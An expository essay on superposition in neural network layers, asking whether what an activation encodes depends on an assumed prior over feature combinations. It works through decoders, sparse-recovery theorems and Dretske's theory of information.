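# Whether the information in a superposed activation depends on an assumed prior

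## How one layer can hold more variables than it has neurons

In superposition, one layer of an artificial neural network stores more variables than it has neurons. A layer is one stage of the network's computation. For each input, it produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation. A variable, or feature, is a property of the input whose value the layer is supposed to store, such as whether a passage is in French or mentions a dog. The simplest arrangement would give each variable its own neuron, and some neurons in image-recognition networks come close to that. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers proposed superposition to explain why.

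When variables share neurons, different combinations of them can produce the same activation. A procedure that recovers the variables therefore has to assume something about which combinations occur, usually that only a few variables are active at once. The activation may carry information about a variable regardless of that assumption, because of the inputs the network was trained on, or it may carry the information only relative to the assumption.

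### Many combinations, one activation

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the simple model on which much later theory builds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h = Wf = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ, with i running from 1 to d.

Here f is the list of the d variable values, and h is the activation, a list of m neuron values. The encoder W is a fixed m × d matrix of weights. Each column wᵢ is one variable's direction in the space of possible activations, and h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its variable's value fᵢ. The step from f to h is linear, but the network may compute the values fᵢ from the raw input in complicated ways.

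The model is idealised. Shi and colleagues cite work on language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. Researchers can also look up W in a toy network, but they have to estimate the directions in a large trained one, which is hard. The difficulty about assumptions arises even for a reader who knows W perfectly, so it is simplest to take W as given.

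When d is greater than m, the equation h = Wf has more unknowns than equations. The null space of W, which is the set of all lists n for which Wn = 0, has dimension at least d − m. Adding a multiple of such an n to f doesn't change the activation, since W(f + tn) = Wf + tWn = Wf for every number t. So if the variables can take any real value, infinitely many f fit the same h.

Suppose the directions for "is in French" and "is a recipe" add up to the direction for "mentions wine". Then the list with 1 for French, 1 for recipe, −1 for wine and 0 everywhere else lies in the null space, so a French recipe that doesn't mention wine produces exactly the same activation as an English passage that mentions wine and isn't a recipe. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with colours, in which a dark red and a salmon pink map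 to the same point on a plane.

The activation h can still determine some of the variables. If wᵢ lies outside the span of all the other directions, every list in the null space has a zero in position i, so h determines fᵢ whatever values the other variables take. This can be true of at most m variables.

Restricting the variables' values also helps. If every variable is either 0 or 1, there are only finitely many combinations, and for almost every choice of real-valued weights, each combination produces a different activation. Some activations can still be so close together that limited neuron precision or a little noise makes them indistinguishable. Restricting the variables to 0 and 1 is already an assumption about which combinations are possible. The combinations that a reader treats as possible form the admissible set, which does not specify how probable each one is.

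### Overlap, interference and sparsity

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so when d exceeds m some directions must overlap. Directions that are merely *almost* perpendicular are far more plentiful: as Elhage and colleagues point out, their possible number grows exponentially with m. The overlap shows up when one tries to read a variable. Take a readout direction vᵢ and form its inner product with the activation:

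vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ)fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ.

The first term is the wanted signal. The sum after it is interference, the contribution of the other variables to the readout of this one. It is zero if the other variables are all zero, and it stays small if few of them are active and the overlaps are small.

Sparsity, the condition that few variables are nonzero at once, is therefore important. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat two forms of it separately. In the first, at most s variables are ever active. This is an admissible set, and it excludes every combination with more than s active variables. In the second, each variable is active independently with some small probability p. This is a prior, an assignment of probabilities to combinations before anyone sees the activation, and it makes combinations with many active variables improbable without excluding any. For example, a limit of one active variable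 rules out the French recipe, while a small p leaves it as an unlikely alternative to the passage about wine.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial variables into fewer neurons and then reconstruct it, and they varied how often each variable was nonzero. A linear network kept only the m most important variables at every level of sparsity. A network with a simple nonlinearity at its output did the same when the variables were dense. As the variables became sparser, it stored more of them along overlapping directions, because the gain from keeping a variable now outweighed the occasional interference. The geometry of W thus depended on the distribution of the training inputs. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far results from such small networks and artificial data generalise.

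A neuron that responds to several properties is not yet proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that one can store two variables along perpendicular directions and rotate the pair by 45 degrees: both neurons now respond to both variables, yet nothing overlaps and nothing is lost. They therefore adopt a definition by Prieto and colleagues that concerns directions. It requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder ψ recover every variable in the set to within a stated tolerance, where the score for variable i is

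Rᵢ² = 1 − E[(fᵢ − ψ(h)ᵢ)²] / Var[fᵢ].

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The expected error E and the variance Var are averages over a distribution of f, so the same weights can satisfy the definition under one distribution of inputs and fail it under another. The claim that a layer stores more *recoverable* variables than it has neurons therefore depends on an assumed distribution.

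### Four kinds of decoder

A decoder is any procedure that estimates the variable values from an activation. The simplest kind, a linear decoder, computes Vᵀh + c, where the columns of V are the readout directions and c is a list of constants. If the variables average zero and have covariance matrix Σ, the linear readout with the smallest expected squared error is ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹h (when that inverse exists), so a different Σ generally gives a different readout of the same activation.

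A second family of readouts adds a nonlinearity, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For variables that are never negative, this removes negative interference without losing any signal. Adding a negative constant before the ReLU also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the real signals. A ReLU readout can succeed where every linear one does badly, so a low score for a linear decoder does not show that the variable is missing.

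Sparse optimisation works differently. Given h, it searches for a list f that reproduces the activation and has few or small nonzero entries, for example by minimising

‖h − Wf‖² + λ Σᵢ|fᵢ|,

where λ sets the weight of sparsity against accuracy. The procedure must solve this problem afresh for each activation. Under suitable conditions on W and on the number of active variables, theorems from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) guarantee that methods of this kind find the right f.

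Interpretability researchers commonly study large networks with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that they train to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that instead of running a search for each activation, an SAE makes a single pass through a learned function, which is much faster but less precise. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) attributes the loss of precision to the form of that function, one linear map followed by a ReLU, which is too simple to recover the full sparse list in general. The part of an SAE called the "encoder" maps activations to variables, so it is a decoder in the sense used above. An SAE also has to learn the directions themselves, which the other three kinds of decoder may take as known.

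*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) uses a result from Lubana and colleagues that, if the noise in the activation is Gaussian, minimising reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty amounts to finding the most probable f under a prior that favours sparse lists. A researcher who sets the penalty is therefore in effect choosing a prior, even if unintentionally.

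### Why mutual information needs a distribution

It would be convenient to bypass decoders and simply measure how much information h holds about fᵢ. The usual measure is mutual information, the average reduction, in bits, of uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. For variables with finitely many values it is

I(fᵢ; h) = H(fᵢ) − H(fᵢ | h),

where H(fᵢ) is the uncertainty about the variable beforehand and H(fᵢ | h) the average uncertainty that remains once h is known. No decoder appears in the formula, and no further processing of h can raise the value. In that sense the measure is independent of any reader.

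It is not independent of a distribution, because both terms come from the joint distribution of fᵢ and h. The weights supply only half of that. They fix which h goes with which f, and someone must still say how probable each f is. Given such a distribution P, the probability of a combination f after one sees h is zero if Wf differs from h, and otherwise

P(f | h) = P(f) / Σ P(f′), summing over all f′ with Wf′ = h.

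So W determines which combinations are consistent with an activation, and P alone determines how probability is divided among them. If P confines the inputs to a set on which no two combinations share an activation, the activation identifies the combination, and I(fᵢ; h) equals H(fᵢ). If P makes fᵢ constant, the mutual information is zero, however clean the variable's direction is. The statement "the layer contains two bits about this variable" is therefore incomplete without a specified distribution.

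Mutual information is also an average over many activations. It does not by itself settle what one particular activation indicates.

### Correlation, information and representation

People who study networks often say that an activation "encodes" a variable, and the word can cover three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the activation correlates with the variable, meaning that the two are statistically dependent across many inputs. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the variable from activations. A successful probe shows that the variable can be decoded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that this does not show that the network depends on the information, which may be left over from earlier processing and never affect the output. The activation may also correlate most directly with a stand-in for the variable the researcher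 had in mind. *Representation in large language models* (2025) allows for this possibility and discusses probes for the truth of a sentence that failed on negated sentences.

A stronger claim is that a particular activation *carries the information that* the variable has a particular value, as smoke carries the information that there is a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this natural meaning, in which the sign, given certain background conditions, entails the state of affairs and so cannot be false. Fred Dretske defined the idea in terms of conditional probability in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on his account too, nothing can carry the information that something is so when it is not. An activation that only raises the probability that a passage is in French correlates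 with French but does not carry the information that the passage is in French.

The third claim is that the activation *represents* the variable as having a value, and representations can be wrong. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that high mutual information is not enough for representation, since a system can depend statistically on something without any of its states standing for it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who puts on prism glasses and reaches to the wrong side of an object. Her visual states depend on the scene as reliably as before, so statistical dependence alone can't explain what has gone wrong.

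The wine example shows how carrying information about something differs from representing it. The activation occurs both for passages about wine and for French recipes, and it correlates with each. If both kinds of passage are possible, the activation carries only the information that one or the other is present. Its occurrence for a French recipe is an error only if it *represents* wine, and then a theory has to explain why its content is "wine" and not "wine, or a French recipe". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In their standard case, a fox in poor light triggers someone's mental symbol for dogs, and a theory has to explain why the symbol means "dog" and not "dog or fox". In a layer with superposition, such disjunctions result from the arithmetic of the layer itself.

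### What changes when only the distribution changes

If the weights W and one activation h stay fixed and only the assumed distribution over combinations changes, does the information that h carries about a variable change too?

The probabilities of the possible causes of an activation h can depend on the assumed prior. Suppose that only wine alone or French and recipe together yield h, and that each variable is active independently with probability p. The odds of a French recipe against a wine passage are then p to 1 − p, so wine is far more likely when the variables are rare. If the distribution is instead that of a library of French cookery books in which wine never comes up without a recipe, the same activation from the same weights must come from a French recipe. All sides can accept this arithmetic. They disagree about which of these distributions, if any, determines the content of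 h.

One view holds that the real distribution of inputs, above all the one the network learned on, determines an activation's content, which is then an objective fact whether or not anyone decodes it. Another holds that an activation has content only relative to a decoder and the prior or admissible set that the decoder assumes, so two decoders with different assumptions can read different things in the same activation without either being mistaken about it. A third holds that the content is determined by how the network's own later layers use the activation.

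## What the sparsity assumption adds to the reading of an activation

Since several combinations of variables can produce the same activation, it is tempting to conclude that an activation in superposition carries no information until someone assumes that few variables are active. A very small example is enough to cast doubt on this. Shi and colleagues work through a layer with one neuron and two variables, where

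h = f₁ − f₂.

Each of the two variables is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The two directions are the numbers 1 and −1, so they lie along the same line.

### Two variables in one neuron

The four combinations of values produce only three activations. If f₁ alone is active, h is 1, and if f₂ alone is active, h is −1. If neither is active, or both are, h is 0.

So h = 1 means "only f₁ is active" for every p strictly between 0 and 1. No other combination of zeros and ones gives that value, and someone who thinks the variables are rare has to read it in the same way as someone who thinks they are common. The only ambiguous activation is h = 0. Before anyone sees the activation, "neither" has probability (1 − p)² and "both" has probability p², so

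P(both active | h = 0) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

The probability of "both" is 0.0001 at p = 0.01, 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.988 at p = 0.9. With the same weights, the same activation almost certainly means "neither" at p = 0.01 and very probably means "both" at p = 0.9.

The mutual information between f₁ and h is an average over the three activations. When h is 1 or −1, no uncertainty about f₁ remains, so whatever uncertainty is left comes from h = 0. Let q stand for the probability of "both" given h = 0, and let H₂(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) be the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability x. Then

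I(f₁; h) = H₂(p) − (p² + (1 − p)²) H₂(q).

| p | P(both active), given h = 0 | Uncertainty about f₁ beforehand (bits) | Information in h about f₁ (bits) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.469 | 0.391 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.469 | 0.391 | 83% |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.081 | 0.079 | 98% |

At p = 0.5 the variables are not sparse, yet the activation still carries half of the information about f₁. At p = 0.99 the variables are almost always active, and the activation carries exactly as much information about f₁ as at p = 0.01. This is because describing each variable by its absence instead of its presence replaces p with 1 − p and only changes the sign of h. h = 0 is easy to interpret when one of its two explanations is much more probable than the other, which is the case both when the variables are rarely active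 and when they are almost always active.

Correlations between the variables matter as well. If p = 0.5 but exactly one of the two variables is active on every input, h is never 0 and carries the full bit about f₁, even though neither variable is rare. If the two variables instead always have the same value, h is 0 on every input and carries no information about f₁, even if both are active on only one input in a hundred. Individually rare variables are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a readable activation, because readability depends on the combinations of values that occur.

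### Which reading, how certain, and how many bits

The claim that an activation's content depends on the prior may mean that the prior affects which reading is right, how certain that reading is, or how many bits the activation conveys. The number of bits an activation conveys about a particular value is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it raises that value's probability.

For h = 1, only the number of bits depends on p. The right reading is always that f₁ is active, and it is always certain. But the activation has raised the probability of this from p to 1, so it conveys log₂(1/p) bits, which is 6.6 bits at p = 0.01, 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. Two people with different priors would learn the same fact from h = 1 and be equally sure of it. They would disagree only about how surprising it was. (At p = 0.01 this activation turns up on about 1% of inputs, which is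 why the average in the table is so much lower than 6.6 bits.)

For h = 0, all three depend on p. The more probable reading changes from "neither" to "both" as p rises past 0.5. At p = 0.5, h = 0 conveys nothing about f₁, because the probability that f₁ is active stays at one half. At p = 0.01, a reader can be almost certain that f₁ is inactive, but mainly because the prior already made it 99% likely to be inactive. The activation adds only about 0.014 bits of information about f₁.

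The reading of h = 1 depends on which values the variables can take, but not on the probabilities of those values. If the variables could also be 2, h = 1 might come from f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1.

### Limits on what is possible

Suppose at most one variable in the small code can be active. This rules out "both", so h = 0 must mean "neither", whatever the probabilities of the three remaining combinations. Without this limit, and with p = 0.01, reading h = 0 as "neither" has about a one in ten thousand chance of being wrong.

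The same thing happens in larger layers. Suppose that every set of 2s columns of W is linearly independent, which means that no weighted sum of them equals zero unless all the weights are zero. Then an activation determines the whole list f, provided that at most s variables are active. To prove this, take two lists f and f′, each with at most s active variables, that produce the same activation:

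1. Since Wf = Wf′, the difference n = f − f′ satisfies Wn = 0.
2. An entry of n can be nonzero only where f or f′ has a nonzero entry, so n has at most 2s nonzero entries.
3. Wn is therefore a weighted sum of at most 2s columns of W, and it equals zero. Because those columns are linearly independent, all the weights are zero.
4. So n = 0, and f and f′ are the same list.

The proof uses no probabilities. Given the limit s, a prior over the remaining combinations can change how many bits an activation conveys, but not which list it identifies or how certain the identification is. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits the theorem to Gorodnitsky and Rao (1997) and Donoho and Elad (2003). The book states the condition in terms of the spark of W, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. A list with fewer active variables than half the spark is the unique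 sparsest list that fits its activation.

The condition is also necessary if the variables can take any real values. If some 2s columns are dependent, there is a nonzero list n with at most 2s nonzero entries and Wn = 0. Putting half of these entries in one list and the other half, with their signs reversed, in another gives two lists that each have at most s active variables and produce the same activation. Since any m + 1 columns in an m-dimensional space are dependent, the guarantee cannot hold for s above m/2. If the weights are random draws from a continuous distribution, any m columns are independent with probability 1, so the guarantee holds up to s = m/2 in exact arithmetic.

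Without a limit on how many variables can be active at once, different sets of values can produce the same activation. For example, three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other add up to zero. If all three variables are active to the same degree t, the activation is t(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = 0, the same as when none is active. No decoder can tell these cases apart, as Shi and colleagues point out, even though the directions are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. This is one of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues found in their trained toy networks.

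Here any two columns are independent but all three are not, so for arbitrary real values the theorem covers only one active variable. If the variables can't be negative, two can be active. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1), so two different lists with the same activation must differ by the same amount in every position. The larger list is then positive everywhere, so all three of its variables are active and a limit of two rules it out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which the three variables are amounts of red, green and blue. They note that with at most two of these present, each point in the plane stands for exactly one colour, but salmon and white can no longer be represented. When two combinations give the same activation, the limit excludes the larger one, so the reading is correct only if that combination does not occur.

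### Between a limit and a full prior

The guarantee fails beyond m/2 active variables. Lai, Li and Mondo (2016), in *Spark-Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization*, consider an encoder with 64 neurons and 128 variables. Any 65 of its columns are dependent, so some list with at most 65 nonzero entries produces an activation of zero. Splitting such a list into parts with 50 and 15 active variables, and reversing the signs in one part, gives two combinations with the same activation.

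Such collisions are rare. Suppose that any m columns of W are linearly independent and that s lies between m/2 and m. Lai and colleagues proved that, whichever s variables are active, almost every choice of their values produces an activation that no other list with at most s active variables produces. The exceptions have zero volume, just as a line in a plane has zero area.

"Almost every" introduces an assumption about probability. To conclude that an activation will in practice have a unique explanation, we must assume that the values do not concentrate on the exceptions. Any continuous distribution of values satisfies this, so we do not need to know which one is correct. The assumption is weaker than a full prior but stronger than a limit on the number of active variables alone. It does not help when all the values are 0 or 1, because every such list could be one of the exceptions.

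The activation can provide some evidence about whether the sparsity assumption is true. In a layer with 100 neurons and a random W, every activation that five or fewer active variables can produce lies in one of finitely many subspaces of the 100-dimensional space, each with at most five dimensions. A dense combination with continuously distributed values has probability zero of landing exactly in any of them. If a list with five active variables reproduces the activation exactly, that is therefore strong evidence that the list is right, at least for a reader who gave sparse lists some probability beforehand. It is not proof, because some dense combinations produce the same activation. Noise also weakens the evidence, because a sparse list then only has to come close to the activation.

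### A thousand variables in a hundred neurons

Suppose that 1,000 variables share 100 neurons, and that all of them vary on every input, independently, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The activation determines 100 weighted sums of the variables exactly. It leaves 900 dimensions of the space of possible lists completely open. If the rows of W are linearly independent, the covariance matrix of f given h is

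I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W,

where I is the identity matrix. The diagonal entries of this matrix add up to d − m = 900, while the total variance was 1,000 beforehand. On average, therefore, a decoder can recover only 10% of a variable's variance. Shi and colleagues give the same limit for linear decoders. For Gaussian variables the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is itself linear, so a more elaborate decoder would not do any better.

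If exactly 10% of a variable's variance is recoverable, the mutual information between the variable and the activation is ½ log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.076 bits. So even here, without any sparsity, the activation carries some information about individual variables, though far too little to determine them.

Suppose at most five of the 1,000 variables are active on any input. With random weights, any ten columns of W are linearly independent with probability 1, so the activation determines all 1,000 values exactly. The encoder can be the same matrix with or without this sparsity assumption.

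The sparse variables can also have the same covariances as the Gaussian ones. If the five active variables are chosen at random and given independent values with mean zero, scaled so that every variable again has variance 1, the variables are uncorrelated with equal variances. The error of the best linear decoder depends only on means and covariances, so that decoder still recovers just 10% of the variance on average. A linear estimate therefore cannot use the extra information that sparsity makes available.

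In the limit of very large layers, the number of neurons needed to recover the variables depends on how often they are active, but not on the distribution of their active values. Suppose each variable is zero with probability 1 − γ and otherwise takes a value from some continuous distribution. Wu and Verdú's *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) shows that the smallest ratio of neurons to variables, m/d, at which an ideal decoder can make the probability of error vanish is γ, and that random linear encoders reach this limit. *Deterministic coding theorems for blind sensing* (2017) restates the result and stresses that the threshold is the same whatever the distribution of the nonzero values. With ten variables per neuron, recovery is possible in this limit if fewer than 10% of the variables are active. Gaussian variables that are always active have γ = 1 and need one neuron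 each.

γ is a special case of the Rényi information dimension, which measures roughly how much of a variable's distribution is continuous. According to *Polarization of the Renyi Information Dimension with Applications to Compressed Sensing* (2013), this dimension is 1 for a continuous variable and 0 for a discrete one with finite entropy. Variables that take only the values 0 and 1 therefore need no sparsity to meet this condition. If the small code is changed slightly, to h = f₁ − 0.9f₂, "both" gives 0.1 and "neither" gives 0, so the ambiguity disappears without any change in the prior.

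Such small gaps are useful only if the neurons are precise enough. Shi and colleagues show that if each neuron's value lies between −R and R, and only values at least δ apart are distinguishable, then m neurons can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ combinations. With 256 distinguishable values per neuron, 100 neurons can distinguish at most 2⁸⁰⁰ combinations. That is too few for 1,000 unrestricted variables with values 0 and 1, which have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. If at most five of the variables are active, there are only about 2⁴³. Perhaps the most practical reason sparsity helps is that it leaves few enough combinations for a layer with limited precision to distinguish.

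### What different decoders can recover

The small code also shows how much the choice of decoder matters. The best linear estimate of f₁ from h = f₁ − f₂ is p + h/2. At p = 0.01, this gives 0.51 when f₁ alone is active, 0.01 when h is 0, and −0.49 when f₂ alone is active. Since f₁ accounts for half of the variance of h, the estimate has R² = 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that this holds for every p, so making the variables rarer does not improve the estimate's R².

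A ReLU decoder, which estimates f₁ as h when h is positive and as 0 otherwise, makes a mistake only when both variables are active. This happens with probability p², and the variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so its score is

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

At p = 0.01 this is 0.99. The decoder does well because it has the right guess for h = 0 built in, and it would do badly at p = 0.99. When p is small and the tolerance is strict enough, some decoder recovers the variables but no linear decoder does, which *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) calls non-linear superposition.

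The limit of 1/2 applies to estimates of a variable's value. To decide only whether f₁ is active, one can check whether h exceeds 1/2, which is a linear readout followed by a threshold. At p = 0.01 this rule is almost always right. So how well a linear readout works depends partly on whether it is used to estimate a variable's value or to detect whether the variable is active.

For larger layers, researchers usually compare decoders by the width (number of neurons) they need. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) require a single linear map to estimate each of d variables to within a tolerance ε, for every combination of at most s active variables with values between −1 and 1. They proved that a width of order s² log d is enough, and that for fixed ε the width must be at least of order (s²/log s) log(d/s), except when d is too small relative to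 s. The required width is therefore nearly quadratic in s. Sparse optimisation can recover every such combination exactly with a suitable encoder whose width is of order s log(d/s), which is nearly linear in s.

The upper bound for linear decoding holds because random directions in a wide enough layer overlap pairwise by less than ε/s, so s active variables together contribute less than ε of interference. The lower bound is harder to prove because the readout directions can differ from the encoder's. The linear estimates are VᵀWf, so VᵀW must be close to the identity matrix, but its rank is at most m. A theorem by Alon implies that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and such a low rank must have some sizeable entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this to every sufficiently large subset of the variables. They then use Turán's theorem, from graph theory, to show that if m is too small,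 some variable has at least 2s others that each interfere with it by more than ε/s. At least s of these shift its estimate in the same direction, and when those s are active together, their interference exceeds ε.

Adding a constant and a ReLU to each linear readout does not remove this limit. Garg and colleagues proved that the width must still be nearly quadratic in s if such a decoder has to identify the active variables for every combination of 0 and 1 values with at most s variables active. The ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output is positive exactly when a variable is active, a threshold on the linear readout would also separate the two cases. The ReLU can still improve the estimated *values*, as it did in the small code.

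### Typical combinations and unlucky ones

These widths apply to decoders that must succeed for every combination in the admissible set, including those in which all the interference has the same sign. In a typical combination, some of the interference is positive and some negative, so much of it cancels. A decoder that only has to work for most combinations can therefore need fewer neurons, but this reduction relies on assumed probabilities as well as a limit on s.

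*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) works out the difference for linear decoding. If the directions are random and the s active variables are fixed in advance, a width of order s log d is enough for all the estimates to be accurate with high probability. For 1,000 variables with five active, no noise, a tolerance of 1/2, and a 90% chance of success, Vompa's formula gives a sufficient width of about 400 neurons. The corresponding formula from Garg and colleagues covers every combination of five active variables and gives about 3,200. That is more than three neurons per variable, so at this size the guarantee is of no use for superposition. Neither figure is the smallest width that would work, and both are far above the ten neurons that can suffice, in exact arithmetic, for an activation to determine the list.

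Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar difference for a ReLU decoder that identifies which variables are active. Their variables are 0 or 1, and their directions are close to perpendicular. If the variables are active independently at random, the decoder succeeds with high probability when the expected number of active variables is well below m/log d. If it must succeed for every combination, the limit is of order √m. For 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every pair overlapping equally, their exact formula guarantees success for every combination of up to three active variables, though they also show a case where the decoder identifies all six active variables. In the random case, the constant the decoder adds before the ReLU generally depends on p, so setting it requires assuming a value for p.

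A decoder can therefore fail on an activation that fully determines the variables. Vompa argues that this may be happening with standard sparse autoencoders. The linear limits apply to their single-pass encoders, but a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) can in principle make the step-by-step corrections used in sparse optimisation. Language models could then store variables too densely for these autoencoders to read. This is still only a possibility, because a transformer's ability to decode this way does not show that trained transformers do so.

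### Whether there is no information without a sparsity prior

An activation in superposition can carry information without a sparsity prior. In the small code, h = 1 shows that f₁ is active whatever the value of p, and even a hundred neurons encoding a thousand dense Gaussian variables carry a little information about each one. But when variables outnumber neurons and can take any real values in any combination, no activation can determine all of them. That requires a restriction on which combinations occur, which can be sparsity, a fixed set of values, a ban on negative values or a strong correlation, alone or together. If only one allowed combination fits each activation, probabilities affect only how many bits the activation conveys. If several fit, probabilities also affect which reading is most probable and how certain it is.

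The uniqueness theorem requires at most s variables to be active, but it doesn't require anyone to assume this. If a network's inputs never contain more than s active variables, each activation corresponds to a single combination of them, even if every available decoder assumes something else and recovers the wrong combination.

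## The view that the real input distribution fixes the content

If only one combination of variables that really occurs can produce an activation, it seems natural to say that the activation carries information about those variables, even if nobody can yet read it. Fred Dretske (1983) defends a general version of this claim in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. He argues that a theory of mind should explain why some physical systems can interpret signals and others cannot, and that it can't do so if its notion of information already presupposes an interpreter. He therefore objects that many cognitive scientists treat information as something that minds impose on otherwise meaningless events.

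He therefore treats information as an objective commodity. It can be in a beam of light, on a printed page or on a magnetic disk, whether or not anyone notices it or knows how to extract it.

### Dretske's definition

Dretske begins with the mathematical theory of communication but sets aside its averages. One can average the *amounts* of information in two messages, but there is no average of the information that someone's grandmother had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married. Content belongs to a particular signal, and he defines it as follows:

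A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here s is the source, F is a property it may have, and k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities at the source. In the simplest case, the receiver knows nothing in advance about the particular input. A fuel gauge then carries the information that there is fuel left if the probability that there is fuel left, given the reading, is 1. The last part of the definition excludes anything that was certain before the signal arrived.

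A signal usually has many contents at once. For example, any signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. None of these contents can be false, just as smoke cannot carry the information that there is a fire when there is no fire.

Dretske also requires the signal to depend lawfully on the source. His thermometer carries information about the temperature of his own room, because it would not read 72°F unless his room were at that temperature. It carries none about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm. *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gives another example, which *Nomic dependencies & contrary-to-fact conditionals* discusses. All of Herman's children have measles, but only by coincidence, so for Dretske the fact that Alice is one of his children does not carry the information that she has measles.

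### From a gauge to a trained layer

On this view, the content of a neural network's activations is objective. How often each combination of variables occurs in the network's inputs is a fact about those inputs, and the weights determine which activation each combination produces. Together, the frequencies and the weights determine the probability of every combination given every activation, by the formula for P(f | h) given earlier. So whether h carries the information that a passage mentions wine is also a fact. A decoder that assumes different frequencies decodes this content incorrectly but doesn't change it.

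The requirement of lawful dependence complicates this argument. The weights satisfy it in one direction because they are a fixed mechanism, so the activation would have differed accordingly if the variables had had other values. But Dretske's definition requires certainty in the opposite direction, from h to f, and that depends partly on which inputs occur.

In the library of French cookery books, for example, the wine activation always comes from a French recipe. If this is because the publisher prints only recipes, the activation carries the information that the passage is a French recipe. It does not carry that information if passages about wine alone merely happen to be missing from those books, because the pattern is then a coincidence, like the measles in Herman's family.

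A defender of the objective view should take the relevant probabilities to be those of the process that produces the inputs, rather than plain counts from a training set. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five active variables out of 1,000, so a training set of a trillion passages could include at most about one in eight of them. Most of the missing combinations might be missing only because the set is too small. People have lasting reasons for writing about wine, or for writing recipes in French, and these reasons also shape texts that the network has not yet seen. The counts in the training set are evidence about the probabilities of this process.

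Dretske later relaxed the requirement. Scarantino reports in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* that by 1988 Dretske accepted any condition, "lawful or otherwise", that explains why a correlation persists. The looser requirement suits a neural network better, since neither its weights nor people's writing habits are laws of nature. It still excludes coincidence and requires the correlation to be perfect.

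### Why Dretske requires probability 1

Dretske's first reason for rejecting a probability threshold such as 0.9 concerns conjunctions. A signal could make it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G, while the probability of both was below 0.9 (0.83 if the two were independent). Under that threshold, the signal would carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, but not the information that s is both F and G, which Dretske finds unacceptable.

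The difficulty grows with the number of variables read from a layer. If 100 independent readings each have a probability of 0.99 of being right, the probability that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With a threshold of 0.9, the joint probability first falls short at eleven readings, where it is 0.895. For all 100 to be right with a probability of 0.99, each would need a probability of about 0.9999.

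Readings from a layer with superposition are often not independent, because the same collision can make several of them wrong. In the one-neuron code h = f₁ − f₂, reading h = 0 as "neither" is either right about both variables or wrong about both, so the joint reading is exactly as reliable as each separate one. If 100 readings are each right with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them are right may be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, depending on how their errors coincide. Reliable individual readings therefore do not guarantee a reliable description of the whole input.

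His second reason is what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect copy of a perfect copy should lose nothing. The principle fails if the threshold for carrying information is a probability below 1. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, the probability of B given C and that of A given B could both be 0.91 while the probability of A given C was below 0.9. C would then not carry the information that A, even though C carried the information that B and B carried the information that A.

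Suppose a variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each stage of a chain copies the previous value with an independent 1% chance of error. After n stages, the probability that the final copy matches the original is ½(1 + 0.98ⁿ), which allows for errors that cancel out. This probability falls below 0.9 at the twelfth stage and is 0.68 at the fiftieth, so the fiftieth copy is a poor guide to the original even though each copy is 99% reliable as a guide to the one before it.

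Finally, Dretske sees no principled place to put a lower threshold. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you can't know from this alone that the ball is red, so he sees no reason to say you have the information that it is red. The same holds for a fair lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket will almost certainly lose, but nobody can know before the draw that a particular one will.

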